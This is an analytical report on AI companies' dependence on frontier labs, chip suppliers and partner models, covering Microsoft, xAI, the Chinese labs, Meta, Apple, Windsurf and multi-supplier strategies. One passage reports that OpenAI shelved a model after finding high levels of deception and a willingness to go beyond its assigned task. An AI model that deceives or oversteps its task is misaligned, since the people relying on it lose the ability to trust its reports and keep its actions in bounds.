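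The licence makes a sudden break unlikely before 2032. Microsoft also has rights to the weights, which puts it in a much stronger position than an ordinary API customer. If OpenAI refused to hand over new models, Microsoft could probably keep using the ones it already had, much as Cursor could keep its copy of Kimi, but those models would be out of date within months.

The two companies' financial ties are stronger than their technical ones. OpenAI is one of Microsoft's largest customers, and its commitment to buy another $250 billion of Azure services helps pay for data centres that Microsoft can also use. A break would reduce Microsoft's income and the value of its stake in OpenAI. Microsoft could absorb those losses better than almost any other company, but they give it a reason to want OpenAI to succeed even while the two compete.

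Microsoft would find it harder to replace Nvidia than OpenAI as a supplier for training. It trained MAI-Base-2 on Nvidia's GPUs. Microsoft also designs its own chip, Maia 200, and reports 40% better performance per watt when running MAI models on it. That reduces its need for Nvidia's chips to serve customers, but doesn't show whether it could train a frontier model on Maia. If Nvidia stopped selling to Microsoft, Microsoft could keep using the GPUs it already has, but its next, larger training run would be at risk.

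By the working definition, Microsoft is largely independent of OpenAI in markets where a cheap and capable model is good enough. It could lose OpenAI and still train a competitive model for Excel or everyday coding. It has not yet built a competitive frontier model, even with OpenAI's help. Its base model trails the frontier by about half a year, and its general reasoning model probably trails by more.

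Microsoft announced MAI-Base-2 just under a year after the October 2025 agreement, but it had already been training large models under the old cap and had years of experience running data centres for OpenAI. A start-up with the same budget would lack that experience and the right to look inside a leading lab.

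## How other new entrants have fared

Microsoft already had money, data centres and a contract with OpenAI when it set out to train its own large model. Most other companies that have tried to reach the frontier lacked at least one of these, so comparing them helps show which shortages do the most harm.

The table mixes money with computing power because few companies disclose both. The "top three" are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which lead the broad rankings.

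| Entrant | Key dates | Money or computing power | Partner hardest to replace | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI, now part of SpaceX | Founded March 2023; in the top three by August 2024 | Equivalent of 620,000 H100s at the end of 2025 | Nvidia | Outside the top three |
| DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai | DeepSeek-R1 close to OpenAI's best models in January 2025 | Z.ai spent $216 million on research computing in a year | Nvidia, for training | Three months or more behind |
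| Meta | Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind in 2024; new start in August 2025 | Equivalent of 1 million H100s at the end of 2025 | Chip suppliers | Ahead on some tests, outside the top three overall |
| Amazon | Ergo, the best American open-weight model in December 2026 | Its own cloud and its own Trainium chips | Chip manufacturers | About six months behind |
| Thinking Machines Lab | First model in July 2026 | $2 billion in its first funding round | Computing suppliers | Behind the best Chinese models |
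| Reflection AI | First model in October 2026 | Billion-dollar computing agreements | Nvidia | Competing with Chinese open-weight models |
| Safe Superintelligence | Founded June 2024 | $7 billion raised | Nvidia | No known release |

### xAI and SpaceX

xAI rose faster than any other start-up in the table, reaching the top three in users' votes within 17 months. Benchmarks suggest a slower climb. Judged by the trend in Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale, xAI was 11.5 months behind the frontier at its worst and came within a month of it in July 2025.

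xAI relied heavily on large amounts of computation. Training Grok 4 would have cost between $700 million and $1.5 billion if each operation had cost the same as for Microsoft's MAI-Base-2. This estimate is rough because xAI trained earlier and on different chips, but few start-ups could spend close to that much on one model.

Staying at the frontier has been harder. Elon Musk set the public release of Grok 4.5 for 9 July 2026, according to *SpaceX Readies Expansion of Grok AI Model* (PYMNTS, 2026). Grok 4.6 followed on 12 August, and *SpaceXAI releases Grok 4.6* (Hall, 2026) reports that the company claimed to have caught up with OpenAI and Anthropic. *SpaceXAI debuts Grok 4.6 model to challenge rival frontier systems* (Ramesh, 2026) adds that Grok 4.6 cost developers much less to use than OpenAI's model.

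Even if the claim was right, it soon went out of date. When Grok 4.6 came out on 12 August, both rival models were already at least four weeks old, since another start-up had compared its own model with them on 15 July. By 1 September, Anthropic was selling Fable 5.1. SpaceX released its next model, Grok 4.7, on 21 September (Deutscher, *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades*, 2026). No SpaceX model led any of the nine tests in October's Intelligence Index.

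The merger with SpaceX gave xAI a parent whose income from rocket launches and satellite internet does not depend on Grok sales. This suggests that a lab near the frontier may need more capital than its own sales can support, although Musk controlled both companies and may have had other reasons to combine them. SpaceX could also afford to buy Cursor, which brought it a popular product and records of how programmers use it.

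A lack of chips doesn't fully explain why Grok has slipped. SpaceXAI had only about a third of OpenAI's computing power at the end of 2025, but in 2026 SpaceX began renting capacity to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month. It could have used at least some of it for Grok. Either its researchers could not use more chips to build a better model quickly enough, or SpaceX decided that $15 billion a year in rent was worth more than the improvement.

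### How the Chinese labs keep up

Chinese labs, by contrast, have stayed fairly close to the frontier without ever leading. Epoch AI finds that every model at the frontier of its index since 2023 has been American, and that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14 months.

The gap may have narrowed recently. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, have been an average of four months and eight points behind closed ones, according to Epoch AI. At the frontier's usual pace of about 14 points a year, eight points should take seven months, not four. The two figures are consistent if the closed labs improved at about 24 points a year during that period. In that case, the open-weight developers also had to speed up to stay four months behind.

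Moonshot's Kimi K3, announced on 16 July 2026, shows how close a Chinese lab can get to the frontier. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that it has 2.8 trillion parameters, almost twice as many as DeepSeek-V4. On the 35 benchmarks for which Moonshot published results, K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. Moonshot chose the benchmarks, so these counts probably overstate K3's performance, but they still put it behind the best American model at the time.

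Copying from American models explains part of this, but the labs are also very good at using limited hardware efficiently. 凤凰网's *DeepSeek开源昇腾平台生产级推理代码DeepInfer 已承接V4.1 Flash流量* (2026) relays a story from Kai-Fu Lee, founder of the Chinese AI company 01.AI. Lee says Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, visited DeepSeek to ask its young engineers for advice about a data-movement bottleneck in Nvidia's chips, and that DeepSeek suggested design changes. Lee links this skill to the team's background in quantitative trading, where firms compete to make hardware respond faster. The anecdote is second-hand and comes from an admirer, but it fits the low training cost of DeepSeek's models.

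The Chinese labs also publish a great deal, including weights, technical reports and some of the software that runs their models. This lets each lab start from the others' results instead of repeating the experiments, which matters most when chips are scarce. Foreign companies benefit too. Cursor built on Moonshot's weights, and both Naver and Microsoft have used Alibaba's Qwen models for smaller jobs. Alibaba therefore supplies other entrants as well as competing with them.

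### DeepSeek's move to Huawei

American export controls are the closest real-life test of what happens when AI labs lose a key supplier. Nvidia could no longer sell its best chips to Chinese labs but continued to supply almost everyone else. The Chinese labs kept training competitive models, several months behind the leaders. The test is imperfect because some companies smuggled chips or rented them abroad.

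DeepSeek is now working on a replacement. At the end of September 2026, it released versions of its low-level software for Huawei's Ascend chips. On 1 December, it published DeepInfer, the code that runs its V4.1 Flash model for the public on those chips, as TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reports.

Two stages of the work determine how well a chip can serve a model. During prefill, the chip processes the whole prompt, many tokens at once, which mainly takes fast arithmetic. During decoding, it produces the answer one token at a time and has to fetch the model's weights from memory at every step, which mainly takes fast memory. 中财网's *DeepSeek昇腾推理规模化落地 国产AI算力商业化提速* (2026) compares Huawei's Ascend 950DT with an unnamed competitor:

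| Measure | Ascend 950DT as a share of the competitor | Ascend chips needed to match one competitor |
|---|---|---|
| Speed for one user when the system is quiet | 94% | 1.1 |
| Total prefill throughput | 33% | 3.0 |
| Total decoding throughput | 42% | 2.4 |

A single user would hardly notice the difference, but DeepSeek needs two or three times as many chips to serve the same number of users. In live use, half of all answers began within 277 milliseconds, even though prompts averaged about 98,000 tokens. DeepSeek can presumably respond this quickly because most of each prompt repeats earlier parts of the conversation, and the system has saved its computations for those parts.

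The slower chips may still be profitable. 中财网 puts the income from each one at about 118 yuan an hour, or roughly $17. That is more than three times the highest rent Tunguz found for Nvidia's B200, though a chip would earn less than $17 when not fully used.

Better software may not close the gap in throughput. DeepSeek's code already reaches 98.5% of the chip's theoretical peak on the step that looks up earlier tokens, according to 中财网's *昇腾+DeepSeek实现推理平权 国产AI算力商业化提速* (2026). Better scheduling could still help, but the lookup step can get much faster only on a faster chip.

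These figures are all for running a model, and training is harder to move to Huawei's chips. 中财网 cites analysts who expect labs to serve customers on Huawei's Ascend chips and keep their Nvidia chips for training. That would help even if no lab ever trained on Ascend. If DeepSeek divides its computing equally between customers and research, as Epoch estimates OpenAI did in 2025, moving all its customers to Ascend would double the Nvidia capacity available for research.

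In *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, Shan and Patel (2026) expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei by 2027 or 2028. They argue that each company has what the other lacks, because DeepSeek can't buy enough computing power and Huawei has no frontier lab to prove that its chips work. Because Huawei is Chinese, the American government couldn't simply order it to stop selling to DeepSeek. But DeepSeek would still depend on one company, and American restrictions also affect how many advanced chips Huawei can make.

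### Meta and Amazon

Meta was close to the frontier in 2024, fell behind, and then rebuilt its AI work almost from scratch. The overhaul began in about August 2025, 14 months before Meta released Muse Wonder on 12 October 2026 (Meta, *Muse Wonder*, 2026). Meta announced the first result, Muse Spark, on 8 April 2026 (Meta, *Introducing Muse Spark*, 2026). The next large step was Muse Wonder, which Meta trained at Prometheus, a data centre of about one gigawatt.

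Meta also changed how it distributes its best models. It gave away the weights of Llama but offers Muse Wonder through an API and a coding tool. A company that had planned to build on Meta's next open weights would have had to find another model.

One of Meta's experiments bears on whether an entrant needs a strong base model of its own. Meta tested Muse Spark 1.3 and Muse Wonder Full, a version of Muse Wonder, at several levels of reasoning effort, on the kinds of tasks it had trained them for and on tasks it had not targeted. When the two models scored the same on the targeted tasks, Muse Wonder Full did better on the others. Meta attributes this to Muse Wonder Full's larger and stronger base model.

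If that is right, a company that post-trains a weaker base model can match a leading model on the tasks it prepared for and still disappoint customers on others. This explanation fits what happened in October, when the best open-weight models fell further behind after Artificial Analysis switched to less familiar tests. However, Meta compared only two models, chose the tasks itself and may have introduced other differences between the models besides the base.

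Muse Wonder leads on several of the agent and coding tests that Meta reports. Results from outside Meta are good but mixed. Meta is still outside the top three on overall capability, though it led one of the nine tests in October's Intelligence Index. Its clearest strength is value for money, partly because of its smallest model, Muse Ember. Meta's *Introducing Our Smallest, Most Efficient Model* (2026) says Muse Ember matches the best score of Anthropic's small model, Claude Haiku 5.5, at about a third of the cost.

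Meta probably fell behind because of its research methods, its staff and how it organised them. It did not lack chips or money. At the end of 2025 it had almost as much computing power as Anthropic, and its advertising business could pay for more. Even with these resources, Meta took more than a year to get back near the frontier. Microsoft took about a year under its new contract to come within half a year of OpenAI's base models. A start-up that promises investors it will reach the frontier within a year would have to move at least as fast as these two companies, which are among the richest in the world.

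Amazon is about six months behind by Raschka's measure, even though it designs its own chips, owns one of the largest cloud platforms and has few of a start-up's problems.

Amazon also has less reason to hurry. It has a large stake in Anthropic, has planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, and sells both companies' models to its cloud customers, so it can earn money from frontier models even if its own stay six months behind. These arrangements also leave it dependent on other labs for the models its most demanding customers want.

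### The start-ups

Thinking Machines Lab, led by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, raised $2 billion in its first funding round, at a valuation of $12 billion. It introduced its first model, Inkling, on 15 July 2026 (Thinking Machines Lab, *Inkling*, 2026). Inkling has 975 billion parameters, of which 41 billion are active, and the company trained it from scratch on 45 trillion tokens of text, images, audio and video. By the usual formula, training took 6 × (4.1 × 10¹⁰) × (4.5 × 10¹³) ≈ 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a little under half as much as MAI-Base-2.

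At Microsoft's cost per operation, the final run would have cost $16 million to $33 million, less than 2% of the money the company raised. It could evidently have paid for a larger run. But the run is only part of the cost of developing a model, and Grok 4 took about 45 times as much computation.

Thinking Machines Lab says plainly that Inkling is not the strongest model available, open or closed. It does better on some tasks than on others. On a leaderboard where people compare two web applications without knowing which model built each, Inkling scored 1257, GPT-5.6 Sol 1260 and Claude Sonnet 5, the leader, 1333. If the leaderboard uses the standard Elo formula, people would prefer Inkling's application to the leader's

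1 ÷ (1 + 10^((1333 − 1257)/400)) ≈ 39%

of the time. The company wants customers to adapt the model to their own work using its fine-tuning service, Tinker, and a model can be good for that without being at the frontier.

Inkling also relied on other labs' work. 董, in *前OpenAI CTO的首款AI大模型*, relays a Financial Times report that Inkling's design draws on DeepSeek-V3 and that its post-training used data generated by Kimi K2.5. Training from scratch would satisfy the Korean government's rule on weights, and Moonshot can't take back data it has already supplied. But Inkling's developer was learning from an older model, and Moonshot announced the newer Kimi K3 the day after Inkling came out.

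Reflection AI, a New York company, unveiled its first model, Beam, on 5 October 2026. It already had billion-dollar computing agreements and deals with several US government agencies, according to *Reflection AI unveils its first open model, Beam* (Forlini, 2026). *Reflection AI open-sources Beam’s weights, post-training recipes* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that the company released the model's weights and post-training recipes later that month.

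Reflection aimed Beam at a Chinese open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 (Constantin, 2026, *Reflection’s first open-weight model, Beam, aims at China’s GLM-5.2*). Thinking Machines Lab had used GLM-5.2 as a comparison in July, so it was at least 82 days old when Beam appeared, and Z.ai has moved on to GLM-5.3. *Reflection AI unveils an open-source Western answer to Chinese labs* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) describes customers who can't use Chinese models or don't want to. The lag matters less to them because Beam only has to be the best model they are willing to run, though Amazon's Ergo now competes for the same buyers.

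Of the three companies, Safe Superintelligence (SSI) has raised the most money but shown the least work. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, founded it in June 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. By August 2026 it had raised $7 billion, according to Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026). 机器之心's *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026) describes SSI as having no revenue, product or published research. One investor had said SSI planned to release its first model in August, but there was no sign of one by early December.

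SSI is betting that a better idea can make up for less computing power. In a 2025 interview that 机器之心 summarises, Sutskever argued that more data and computation still help but are unlikely to bring another leap like those of the previous decade. He thinks the deeper problem is that models generalise far worse than people. A lab that solved this might need much less computation than its rivals.

But even SSI wants far more chips. It says an investment from Nvidia will let it increase its computing power tenfold within 12 months (Dina, 2026, *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*). If OpenAI's and Anthropic's spending is growing three- to fourfold a year, SSI would narrow the gap with them by a factor of about three in that time. The $7 billion would last about nine weeks at Anthropic's recent rate of spending on computing.

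Nvidia has invested in both SSI and Reflection, and it has a good reason to want more labs. Google trains on its own chips, and Anthropic can move work to Google's and Amazon's chips, so new labs that buy GPUs make Nvidia less dependent on the leaders. Nvidia's interest makes it easier for start-ups to raise money, but the same company can then be both their investor and their main supplier, and they would have trouble replacing it in either role.

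### Reaching the frontier and staying there

Staying at the frontier has become harder because it moves faster. Epoch AI finds that the frontier of its index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. If a lab released a model exactly as good as the best one available, it would stay within five points of the frontier for ten months at the slower rate, but only a little over four months at the faster one.

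An entrant therefore has to start its next model before it knows whether the last one will sell. xAI reached the top with one generation of models but hasn't returned to the top three since, despite releasing new models every five or six weeks since July 2026. Moonshot has never reached the top but has produced a series of models about three months behind the leaders. Moonshot's record is probably better evidence that a new lab can keep going, though xAI's is clearer evidence that an outsider can reach the top.

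Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI employees, is the best example of an entrant that reached the frontier and stayed there. It entered when the frontier was much cheaper, and spent $433 million on computing in all of 2023. SSI has raised 16 times that amount and is still a small lab by 2026 standards. Anthropic's success shows that a newcomer can overtake its founders' former employer, but a company starting now would need much more money to do the same.

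A large amount of computing power looks necessary, since each of the top three labs had the equivalent of more than a million H100s at the end of 2025, but Meta's record suggests that it isn't enough. A good model may also help a lab get computing power, since investors and suppliers give more to labs that already have one.

These records leave out companies that failed early. Microsoft, Amazon and Google hired founders of Inflection, Adept and Character.AI in 2024, and those start-ups stopped competing at the frontier. People remember them because they had released products or had famous founders. A company that spent $200 million on failed training runs, then closed or turned to consulting, may never have announced that it was trying to build a frontier model.

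Estimating an entrant's chance of success requires knowing how many companies tried. Three successes would make a well-funded attempt look like a reasonable bet if ten companies had tried, but reckless if sixty had. The OECD counted 47 developers of language models in April 2026, but most were not aiming for the frontier, and the count leaves out any that gave up before releasing a model.

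## The choices open to a company that relies on a partner's models

Given those odds, most companies that need AI will decide not to try to build a frontier model. They still have to choose how much to buy, from how many suppliers, and whether to train any models themselves. They have roughly five options, and many companies use more than one.

| Option | Main cost | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One partner's models | A fee, reportedly about $1 billion a year in Apple's case | Apple and Google |
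| Several partners, with software that picks a model for each request | Fees, plus the cost of building and testing that software | DoorDash's code review |
| An open-weight base, adapted in-house | Chips or hosting, plus post-training; often nothing for the weights | Airbnb; Cursor's Composer 2 |
| Own models, some months behind the leaders | Roughly $150 million to $750 million of research computing for a base model like MAI-Base-2, plus staff | Microsoft |
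| Own models at the frontier | Nearly $10 billion a quarter on computing and infrastructure | Anthropic |

Buying access to a partner's model is not always the cheapest option. Apple's reported fee for one year is higher than the estimated cost of all the research computing behind MAI-Base-2, although that estimate leaves out staff and the cost of serving users.

### Apple's decision to buy from Google

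Apple could afford any of the five options. In a joint statement on 12 January 2026, Apple and Google announced a multi-year agreement to base Apple's next models on Google's Gemini models and cloud technology (Google, 2026). Apple said it had compared the alternatives and found Google's technology the most capable foundation. The companies kept the terms secret, but Bloomberg's *Apple, Google Confirm Multiyear Deal for AI Technology, Siri* (2026) gives a planned price of about $1 billion a year, which Anthropic spends on computing and infrastructure in about nine days.

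Apple used Gemini to develop its own models rather than simply putting Gemini on the iPhone. In June, it described five models "custom-built in collaboration with Google", two of which run on the device and three on servers. MacRumors' *Apple's New AI Models Contain 'None' of Google's Gemini Assistant* (2026) reports that Apple refined four of them using outputs from Gemini, which is distillation with Google's permission. The fifth and most capable, AFM 3 Cloud Pro, handles complex reasoning and agent tasks, and runs on Nvidia GPUs in Google's data centres. The Information adds that Apple has complete access to Gemini in its own data centres and can use it to make smaller models. It is unclear whether any of Apple's models started from Gemini's weights. Apple says only that they shared "a common initial foundation".

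If Google withdrew, the models on people's phones would keep working. Apple would lose its supply of Gemini outputs, the Google chips it used for pretraining, and the data centres that run its best model, Pro. Losing Pro might hurt less than it seems. Apple's own graders preferred the ordinary server model to its 2025 predecessor on 64.7% of prompts and the predecessor on only 8.7%, while Pro raised overall satisfaction by about another 10%. Apple could probably still handle everyday Siri requests without Pro, but perhaps not the agent tasks. It would also need the right to keep using models it made with Google's help, and the public doesn't know whether the contract grants that right.

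Google has a strong reason to keep supplying Apple with models. It pays Apple about $20 billion a year to be the iPhone's default search engine, according to *Apple’s Foundation Models Will Be Gemini*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. That is about twenty times what Apple reportedly pays for the models. A start-up buying from Google would not have comparable leverage. The article describes the agreement as a way for Apple to leave an immensely costly competition at a low price and without having to share data.

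Apple may still change course. Levytam (2026), in *Ternus Reportedly Urges Federighi to Accelerate Apple's AI Plans*, reports that Apple's new chief executive, John Ternus, pressed in a private meeting for a more ambitious AI plan from the head of software.

### What a supplier can do to its customers

A supplier can quickly restrict access to its models, as Windsurf, a start-up with an AI code editor, found in June 2025. Anthropic sharply reduced Windsurf's direct access to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet after reports that OpenAI was buying the company for $3 billion. The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025) quotes Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan as saying it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". Kaplan also cited a shortage of computing power and a preference for lasting partnerships. Techzine's *Windsurf,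 acquired by OpenAI, gets the cold shoulder from Anthropic* (2025) points out that nobody had confirmed the purchase and that, as far as the public knew, Windsurf was still independent.

Windsurf fairly quickly replaced part of what it had lost by finding other companies to host the older Claude models, according to *Gemini 2.5 Pro June update now available in preview*. In the meantime, it cut its price for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro by a quarter and removed the affected Claude models for free and trial users, as Neowin reported in *Anthropic cuts off Windsurf's Claude 3.x access*.

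Windsurf had more trouble with the newest models. Anthropic did not give it direct access to Claude 4 at launch, and customers who wanted to use Claude Sonnet 4 in the editor needed their own Anthropic account. The American Bazaar notes that Cursor, Devin and GitHub Copilot all seemed to have Claude 4 on the first day. Anthropic had a motive to favour its own coding tool, Claude Code, which it had launched that February. But those three tools also competed with Claude Code, which makes Kaplan's explanation more believable.

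Anthropic was worried that OpenAI would buy Windsurf. *Powers Realign in AI-Assisted Coding* reports that OpenAI's bid failed, Google hired Windsurf's leaders and licensed its technology, and Cognition, the maker of Devin, took over the rest. It is hard to tell how much losing Claude contributed to Windsurf's break-up, but the case shows that a supplier can cut off a customer over something it only expects the customer to do.

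A supplier can also upset a customer's plans without singling anyone out. On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the company had found high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond the assigned task. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied* (Gangwar, 2026) says customers had expected the model to work much better without human help. GPT-6 Astra was less than a month old at the time, and the delay was short because GPT-6.2 Astra arrived in November. But a company that had timed a product launch for October could only wait or switch suppliers.

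Some customers never get a supplier's best model. In November 2026 Anthropic released two versions of one underlying model. Anyone can buy Claude Fable 5.2, which has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, while organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research must apply for Claude Mythos 5.2. A small security firm could lose business to a competitor whose application succeeded, but it might not have to wait long for a substitute. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) cites an American lab's finding that a Z.ai model that anyone can download could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld from general release five months earlier.

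Price rises have been a smaller problem so far. Zhang and colleagues found that list prices of existing models hardly change, but a supplier can still make customers pay more by retiring a cheap model and leaving them with a more expensive successor.

### Why a second-best model pays

A company can gain from having its own model even if it never uses it in place of the partner's. Suppose a deal with a partner creates 10 units of value, and without the deal the buyer would get *d* from its fallback and the partner would get nothing. The deal adds 10 − *d*. If the two sides split that gain equally, the buyer ends up with

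*d* + (10 − *d*)/2 = 5 + *d*/2.

| Value of the buyer's fallback | Gain from the deal | Buyer receives | Partner receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 8 | 6 | 4 |
| 6 | 4 | 8 | 2 |

Improving the fallback from 2 to 6 earns the buyer 2 more units, so the improvement is worth paying up to 2 for. The buyer still signs the deal, because the deal is worth 8 to it and the fallback is worth 6. An observer who saw only that the buyer kept using its partner's model might conclude that it had wasted the money it spent on its own model.

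The fallback also protects the buyer if the partner withdraws. If the chance of that is 10%, the buyer can expect 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 2 = 5.6 with the weaker fallback and 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 6 = 7.8 with the stronger one. The difference is 2.2, up from 2 when there is no risk of withdrawal. At this level of risk, most of the benefit comes from better terms rather than from the protection.

The equal split assumes that the buyer can use its fallback while the two sides negotiate. If the buyer could use it only after leaving for good, the partner would have less reason to worry and could offer an even split of the whole 10. A buyer whose fallback was worth 2 would do better to accept 5 than to leave. A buyer whose fallback was worth 6 would get only 6, just enough to stop it from leaving, instead of 8. A model that already works in a product is therefore a much better bargaining tool than a plan to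 build one. Microsoft's model for common Excel tasks helps the company bargain in this way, whatever the model's rank on general benchmarks.

Scarce computing power strengthens the partner's bargaining position. If Anthropic could sell the same capacity to another customer for 3 units, the deal with a buyer whose fallback is worth 6 would add only 1, and that buyer would end up with 6.5 instead of 8. Windsurf was in a weak position partly because Anthropic had other customers waiting.

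### Dividing the work among several models

The cheapest way to get a fallback is to use several suppliers from the start. In July 2026, Andy Fang, co-founder of the food delivery company DoorDash, said the software that reviews its engineers' code sends simpler work to Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.6 and harder work to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. According to ComplexDiscovery's *DoorDash AI Inquiry Turns Model Selection Into a Governance Test*, DoorDash found that this pair cost less and did better on the company's own benchmark than the two Claude models it had been using. Some of the improvement must have come from Fable 5 being a newer model, so the result doesn't show how much splitting the work helped.

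A company can save money by sending easy tasks to an open-weight model and the rest to a closed one. Suppose the open-weight model costs a tenth as much per task, and 80% of tasks are easy enough for it. The average cost per task falls to 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.28 of the closed model's. If the open-weight model gets a tenth of its tasks wrong and the closed model has to redo them, the average rises by 0.08 to 0.36. The company can still save money if the open-weight model makes quite a few mistakes, provided that the company notices them.

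Dividing work by difficulty reduces costs more than it reduces dependence. DoorDash has two suppliers for its code reviewer, but only one for the hard reviews. If Anthropic cut it off, DoorDash would have to use Kimi for the reviews it had judged too difficult for that model. To pass the withdrawal test, a company needs a second supplier for its hardest tasks and has to test that supplier's model in advance. Few companies seem to do this, given how many firms in Microsoft's data used only one model.

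### American companies and Chinese open weights

The third option is to download a model and adapt it, which for many American companies has meant a Chinese model. In April 2026 two committees of the US House of Representatives began to investigate the practice, and on 20 November their Republican chairmen, John Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, published the findings. According to the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), the investigators questioned Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes Cursor.

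Airbnb runs its own versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. Each day, the models help with about 80,000 exchanges with guests and hosts and summarise roughly 250,000 support cases and calls, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 to run, and neither company had paid a Chinese developer anything.

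The case for using these Chinese models is that they are good enough for the work, companies can adapt them freely, and nobody can take back a copy. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, called Qwen "fast and cheap", according to Semafor's *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI*. The chairmen of the investigating House committees accept much of this. Their July letter to DoorDash, quoted in the House Select Committee on China's *House Committees Investigate DoorDash’s Use of Chinese AI* (2026), recognised that companies choose Chinese models for competitive capabilities, lower costs and greater customisation. Their report also says that running the models in the United States substantially reduces the risk of sending users' data to China, and that no American developer yet matches the models' combination of price, performance and flexibility.

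The report nevertheless treats the trend as a security risk and compares it to the spread of equipment from Huawei and ZTE. American phone companies bought that equipment because it was cheap and worked well, despite a 2012 warning from Congress, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. The House Homeland Security Committee also argues that Chinese developers sell below cost with state support to make foreign companies dependent on them, and that the terms are already becoming stricter. Some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models.

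The comparison with Huawei is weakest on the difficulty and cost of removal. DoorDash told investigators that replacing one model built into a larger system could take six months, but that it could switch away from most of its other uses almost immediately. Taking equipment off thousands of phone masts is much harder. The money at stake can also be modest. If each of Airbnb's 250,000 daily summaries took 5,000 tokens of input, processing that input with Anthropic's top public model at $8 per million tokens would cost $10,000 a day, or about $3.7 million a year. A company as large as Airbnb could pay that if it had to. The tighter licences and possible restrictions mainly threaten future models, so they matter most to a company like Cursor that needs a better base model every year.

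The chairmen have a stronger case about hidden use. Cursor, for example, didn't mention the Kimi base when it launched Composer 2. Even spending figures don't show how widely companies use free models. One of the report's 12 recommendations is an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product and where they came from. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists other recommendations, including an American programme for open-weight models and a ban on Chinese ones in federal contract work and sensitive parts of critical infrastructure.

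Such a ban would cut companies off from a supplier, at least for some of their work. Alibaba cannot take back a copy of Qwen that an American company has already downloaded, but Congress could still restrict its use, so it is prudent to keep a tested American alternative ready even if it costs more. According to the report, Chinese models may also behave differently in ways that ordinary tests miss. A company can check for such behavior, in Chinese or American models, only as far as its own tests allow.

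### Staying three to six months behind

In April 2025, Microsoft AI chief Mustafa Suleyman argued for building models but deliberately letting others go first. He told CNBC that a company that waits three to six months can build a model more cheaply and concentrate on specific uses, an approach he called "off-frontier" (Newsio, *Microsoft AI chief Suleyman sees advantage in building models*, 2025). He also described the strategy as playing "a very tight second", given how much capital these models need (OODA Loop, article of the same title).

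At the time, Microsoft's contract with OpenAI still limited how much computation Microsoft could use for its own models. Suleyman may have been presenting this restriction as a choice, but his argument could still be right.

The table estimates how much a follower saves by waiting and how far behind it falls. At the illustrative rates used earlier, fivefold a year for frontier growth and threefold for efficiency, a follower's run shrinks relative to a new frontier run by a factor of 15 for each year of delay. The other columns show how far behind the follower would be on Epoch AI's index at three rates of progress: 6 points a year for models without reasoning, 14 points a year for the frontier since September 2024, and the 24 points a year that Epoch's figures for 2026 imply for closed labs.

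| Delay | Follower's computation, as a share of a new frontier run | Gap at 6 points a year | Gap at 14 points a year | Gap at 24 points a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 51% | 1.5 | 3.5 | 6 |
| 6 months | 26% | 3 | 7 | 12 |

Suleyman was right that the saving is large. But models now improve faster, so the same delay leaves a follower two to four times as far behind as it once did. This weakens the strategy wherever customers want the best model available. In programming, a frontier model's share of usage halves in about nine weeks, so a model that matches the leaders of six months ago arrives after most of those customers have switched to other models.

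Trailing the frontier has done much less damage where customers need a fixed level of quality. A model that can summarise a phone call well enough remains useful when a better one comes out, and a company behind the frontier can build such a model for less each year. The clearest case is translation, where older models keep their users.

The strategy also suits a company that puts models into its own products better than one that sells access to them. In Zhang and colleagues' data, the price of a given level of capability falls by about 70% a year, or 45% in six months. At the rates in the table, the computation needed to train a model to that level falls by 42% in six months. If a company that sells access waits that long, its training computation therefore falls by about the same proportion as the price it can charge. Microsoft avoids most of that loss in price because its customers pay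 for products such as Excel rather than for tokens.

The Chinese labs' record suggests that a lag of this size is achievable. The November House report says the assumption of a six-month lag no longer holds in cybersecurity, but its example is a five-month gap. Barry put the lag in that field at six to seven months, so there is little evidence of a sudden change.

A follower's independence depends partly on how it keeps up with the leader. Distillation is the cheapest way, but in a later interview with Semafor Suleyman called it a shortcut that often leads to a dead end. He argued that it works for small models with specific tasks, but that general-purpose models built on another lab's outputs eventually fall behind because nobody outside that lab knows what it prioritised in its training data. Microsoft has an interest in making this argument because it chose the more expensive route. But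 a follower that distils also needs the leader's permission or a way around its defences, and Apple has Google's permission only as long as their agreement lasts.

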